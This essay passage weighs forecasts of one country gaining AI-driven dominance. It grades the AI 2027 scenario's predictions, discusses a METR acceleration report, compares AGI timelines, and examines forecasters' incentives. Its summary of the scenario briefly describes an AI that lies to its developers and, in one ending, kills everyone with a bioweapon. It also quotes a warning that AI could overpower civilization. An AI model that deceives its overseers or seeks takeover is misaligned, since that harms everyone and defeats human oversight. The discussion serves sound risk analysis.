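OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its systems have sped up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent. Progress gets much faster in 2027, and the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, gives a multiplier for each milestone. A multiplier of 4 means the company makes four months' worth of algorithmic progress in one month.

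| Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| Superhuman remote worker | 100 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

At a multiplier of 250, a month of research equals about 21 years at the old pace, so a lead of a few months matters a lot in the story. In mid-2026, China's DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI projects. Early in 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model.

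OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, the US government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the United States combines its leading projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. China, whose own superintelligence is weaker and has less compute, accepts a deal on American terms.

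The AI Futures Project concludes that the leading country will "by default accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage", and that the race will therefore end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Only the scenario's second ending resembles American dominance, and in it a committee holds the power. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare".

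### How its predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the progress the scenario predicted for the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the group revised this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

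The table compares some of the predictions with the authors' own findings. The last two rows come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026).

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
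| Gap between the top American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Starts in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the group averaged across categories instead. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score for AI's effect on research came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping in the first place. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent.

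Financial reports from 2026 give mixed support to the scenario. In it, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation that year. Reuters (August 2026), citing one source, put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. But in September OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (September 2026).

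These are good results for a scenario of this kind, but they are weak evidence about dominance because most of the successful predictions concern technology and business. The authors got China's lag about right, but they count the chapter in which Beijing makes AI a national priority as a miss. They still consider 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, while the 80,000 Hours figure of a 16-fold American advantage would put it at 6 percent or less. The tight race between American companies also counts against the scenario, since a company only weeks ahead of its competitors is poorly placed to dominate anyone. The scenario sets the theft, the merger of American projects and the deal with China in 2027 or later.

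Kokotajlo's earlier record is also uneven, with better predictions of what AI would be able to do than of what governments and propagandists would do with it. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years, which his co-author Scott Alexander praises as remarkably accurate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. But he predicted American chip controls for mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

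Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't prove that a forecaster is right about AGI either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid gains and still think AGI is far away if they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

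### The November revision

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report that changed many forecasts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, and that AI itself caused most of the speedup. Until then, public benchmarks had shown fast but fairly steady progress.

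Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. METR had estimated a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total acceleration and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

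The size of the revision is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was below 4 percent under even the group's most aggressive model. Either that model or METR's estimate is badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues have not firmly concluded where their model failed. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

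Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects that the report does not address the step from automated research to superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that people with later forecasts usually doubt this step, since an AI that excels at AI research may lack the data to master other fields. He also suspects that more compute for experiments drove much of the acceleration. If so, progress could slow again when chip supply grows more slowly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

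Lifland and colleagues think that if such an AI researcher arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself. An early breakthrough would therefore make the first condition for dominance more likely to be met, but poor security would make it harder to keep a lead.

### Forecasts of AGI

Other forecasters give much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. The report's dates are conditional on this happening.

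The forecasting site Metaculus has questions on two AI milestones. The first is "weakly general" AI, which must pass a mixture of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The second is stricter and also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The table also includes median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all of its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

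| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals | 2050 |

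Different definitions explain some of the spread, but not why AI Futures forecasters see a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 of something close to what the expert panel expects around 2050. All the forecasts in the table predate METR's report, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But Lifland now expects a harder milestone at least two and a half years sooner than he expected the Automated Coder in April, and forecasts that move that far in seven months can easily move back.

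Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is hard to test because the company didn't say exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a stricter definition to make the prediction testable, then gave it a probability of about 6 percent. That estimate, too, predates METR's report.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive covers only the first of the five conditions for dominance. There seems to be no published probability that any country will become dominant through AI within the next five years. The closest is Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of 30 percent, which was for a single AI project and had no deadline. The most alarming recent warnings are about a catastrophe for every country, including the leader, rather than one country's dominance. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that after an intelligence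 explosion, AI systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even when each is improbable. The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when writing began, but nobody claimed that events would follow the scenario step by step.

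Readers tend to overestimate the likelihood of detailed scenarios. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking professional forecasters in 1982 about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the combined event can't be more likely than either of its parts. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it gave a reason for the break. Details such as a stolen model or a secret data center can make an AI scenario seem more likely in the same way.

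Scenarios written one step at a time can also place events too early. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Suppose a path to dominance has five independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking six months and a 40 percent chance of taking 18. A writer who always picks the likelier duration gets a 30-month timeline, but the chance that all five steps go that fast is only 8 percent. The most likely total is 54 months.

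### Turning a scenario into a forecast

A forecast of dominance must name the actor, the deadline and the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* shows why the outcome needs a careful definition. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The reviewer rated this "mostly false" but had trouble judging it, because AI was far better than people at some things and worse at others. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his own project would have AGI, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. That prediction was just as wrong, but much easier to check.

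Skeptical forecasts need clear definitions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Readers might disagree about whether METR's report and the break-in at Hugging Face have already disproved this.

Dominance is harder to define than AGI. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the AI race guarantees no benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how AI leads to an advantage and then to something worth having, such as profit or military success. A forecast should say which kind of success it means. Here are two versions with a five-year deadline:

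- **Military:** by the end of 2031, the United States makes China shut down its most advanced AI projects by threatening force that China can't resist or answer.
- **Economic:** by the end of 2031, the United States produces more than half of the world's output, up from about a quarter.

The military version would not count a country that had a decisive advantage but chose not to use it, as the United States might. It is still better than "dominance", because people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it had happened.

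The next step is to give each of the five conditions a probability. If each is 50 percent likely, the probability that all five hold is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. But each estimate must assume that the earlier conditions have been met, which can change the result a lot. In a simple example, there are two equally likely worlds, one where AI progress is fast because of an intelligence explosion and one where it is slow.

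| Chance of each condition in the fast world | In the slow world | Average | All five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Judging each condition separately would give 50 percent every time and suggest that dominance was very unlikely. In the last row, that estimate would be too low by a factor of almost ten. Once the first condition comes true, the world is probably the fast one, so the chance of the next rises to 82 percent and the chances of the later ones to about 90 percent. Most of the disagreement about dominance is therefore about how likely the fast world is and how much easier it would make the later steps. A nuclear deterrent or a shortage of factories might remain an obstacle in both worlds.

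Alternative routes also raise the total chance, but by less when they share conditions. At 50 percent per condition, the military route has a 3 percent chance of succeeding and the economic route, which skips the nuclear condition, has a 6 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 6 percent, because the military route requires everything the economic route does. If a rival's government had an independent 5 percent chance of collapsing under political and economic pressure, the total would rise to about 11 percent.

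### Signs to watch

A good forecast also lists the signs we should see along the way if it is right. The AI Futures Project tracks company revenues and valuations, the length of the coding tasks that AI can do, and studies of how much AI speeds up AI research. These all concern the first condition. The table also includes possible signs for the other conditions.

| Condition | Signs that it is coming true | Signs that it isn't |
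|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives | Research keeps accelerating when the supply of chips and staff doesn't | Progress slows whenever chips run short |
| The lead outgrows copying | Chinese companies take more than a year to match American models | They match restricted models within a few months |
| The lead becomes output or arms | Productivity grows by 5 percent a year, and new weapons go from design to use in a year or two | AI use spreads, but finished products and weapons arrive no faster |
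| Nuclear retaliation stops deterring | A rival gives way on an issue it had called vital | A rival adds warheads and decoys, and the leader stays as cautious as before |
| Counter-moves fail | Allies accept the leader's terms, and chip supplies continue | Embargoes, sabotage, inspections or long pauses delay the leader |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. If China dispersed its missiles and gave more officers the authority to launch, this might mean its deterrent was in danger, or that China had made it safer. The most important evidence might also be secret, such as a company's internal models or a navy's success in tracking submarines.

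The order of the signs also matters. In a fast world, AI research would accelerate first, and factories and armies would follow later, if at all. The METR report may be the first sign in the table's top row. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project expected that by the end of the year it would still be hard to be confident whether the explosive phase would begin in 2027, which proved right.

### What wargames and thought experiments can do

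Wargames test how people behave inside a scenario. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races destabilized the game world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. RAND has run exercises in which participants act as senior US officials during a crisis involving advanced AI.

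These games can show that a plan depends on information nobody would have, or that two governments interpret the same warning differently, but they can't measure how likely dominance is. If the leader won half of the 43 games, that result would mostly reflect the designers' decisions about how fast AI improves and what superintelligence can do. The players also know that nobody will die. Organizers could learn more by changing one rule at a time, such as letting stolen models work immediately in half of the games, and seeing whether the winners changed.

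Thought experiments can show what a claim depends on. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the American nuclear monopoly. A country about to fall behind must surrender or try something desperate, and the leader must either strike while it can "automatically win" or give up its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason. The reasoning would be sound if the leader could win at once, but in mid-1947 the United States had only 13 bombs. The thought experiment correctly identifies a dangerous incentive but doesn't establish whether the leader has enough weapons to act on it. The equivalent question for AI is how quickly software can be turned into military and economic power.

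### Are such probabilities too weak to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a trustworthy probability must rest on either a record of similar events, such as an insurer's accident data, or well-tested theory, such as the laws used to calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither, so they regard the numbers as feelings expressed as percentages. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions adds little support, they argued, because exaggerating the chance of very rare events hardly changes the forecaster's score. In their view, governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of these estimates.

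The same criticism applies to forecasts of dominance. There is no good historical reference class, and the growth models depend on quantities that nobody has measured. The illustrative totals of 3 and 33 percent differ about tenfold, though neither rests on absurd assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school is betting that the degree will still be worth having years later, whether or not they put a number on it. A government that does nothing about AI-driven dominance has likewise judged that it is unlikely or that nothing would help. Writing an estimate down at least lets other people criticize it.

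Both arguments are partly right, and which matters more depends on the decision. Suppose better protection against model theft is worthwhile if the chance of dominance is at least 1 percent, while a preventive attack on a rival's data centers makes sense only if the chance is above 50 percent. A government would then protect its models and not attack, whether it estimated the chance at 3 percent or 33 percent. If a measure were worthwhile only above 10 percent, the two estimates would lead to different choices, and a government would need some other reason to adopt it. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they take longer.

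### Who gains from these claims

AI companies know the most about their own models and have the most money at stake. A prediction that the leader will soon be out of reach attracts investors and strengthens the case for government support. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that the companies hold most of the insight into their models' strengths and weaknesses. Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release, including for the evidence behind METR's report. METR itself has access only at Anthropic's discretion, which critics consider a weakness in an independent check.

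Governments and armed forces have reasons to exaggerate a rival's progress. In 1957, the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika's Russian summary of an essay in *Foreign Policy*. The Soviet Union actually had a handful. The forecasters based their number on what Soviet factories could produce, which is a little like inferring China's plans from the number of chips it could buy. The forecast also helped justify more American missiles.

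People who warn about AI also have interests, though usually in a cause or a reputation more than in money. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and a forecast for 2027 makes it more urgent. *My AI Predictions for 2027* looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. Mother Jones describes the people who worry about AI takeover as a small world in which several of the most influential voices know one another well. When many of them shorten their forecasts after reading the same redacted report, that is roughly one new piece of evidence.

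The Air Force could have been right about the missiles, and Anthropic may be right about its AI, even though each had an interest in its claim. But because of such interests, predictions deserve more weight when they go against the interests of the person making them, when they come with a date and a definition, or when someone with no stake has seen the data. Cotra herself thinks the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence, and AI companies could supply some of it by letting independent researchers publish what they find.
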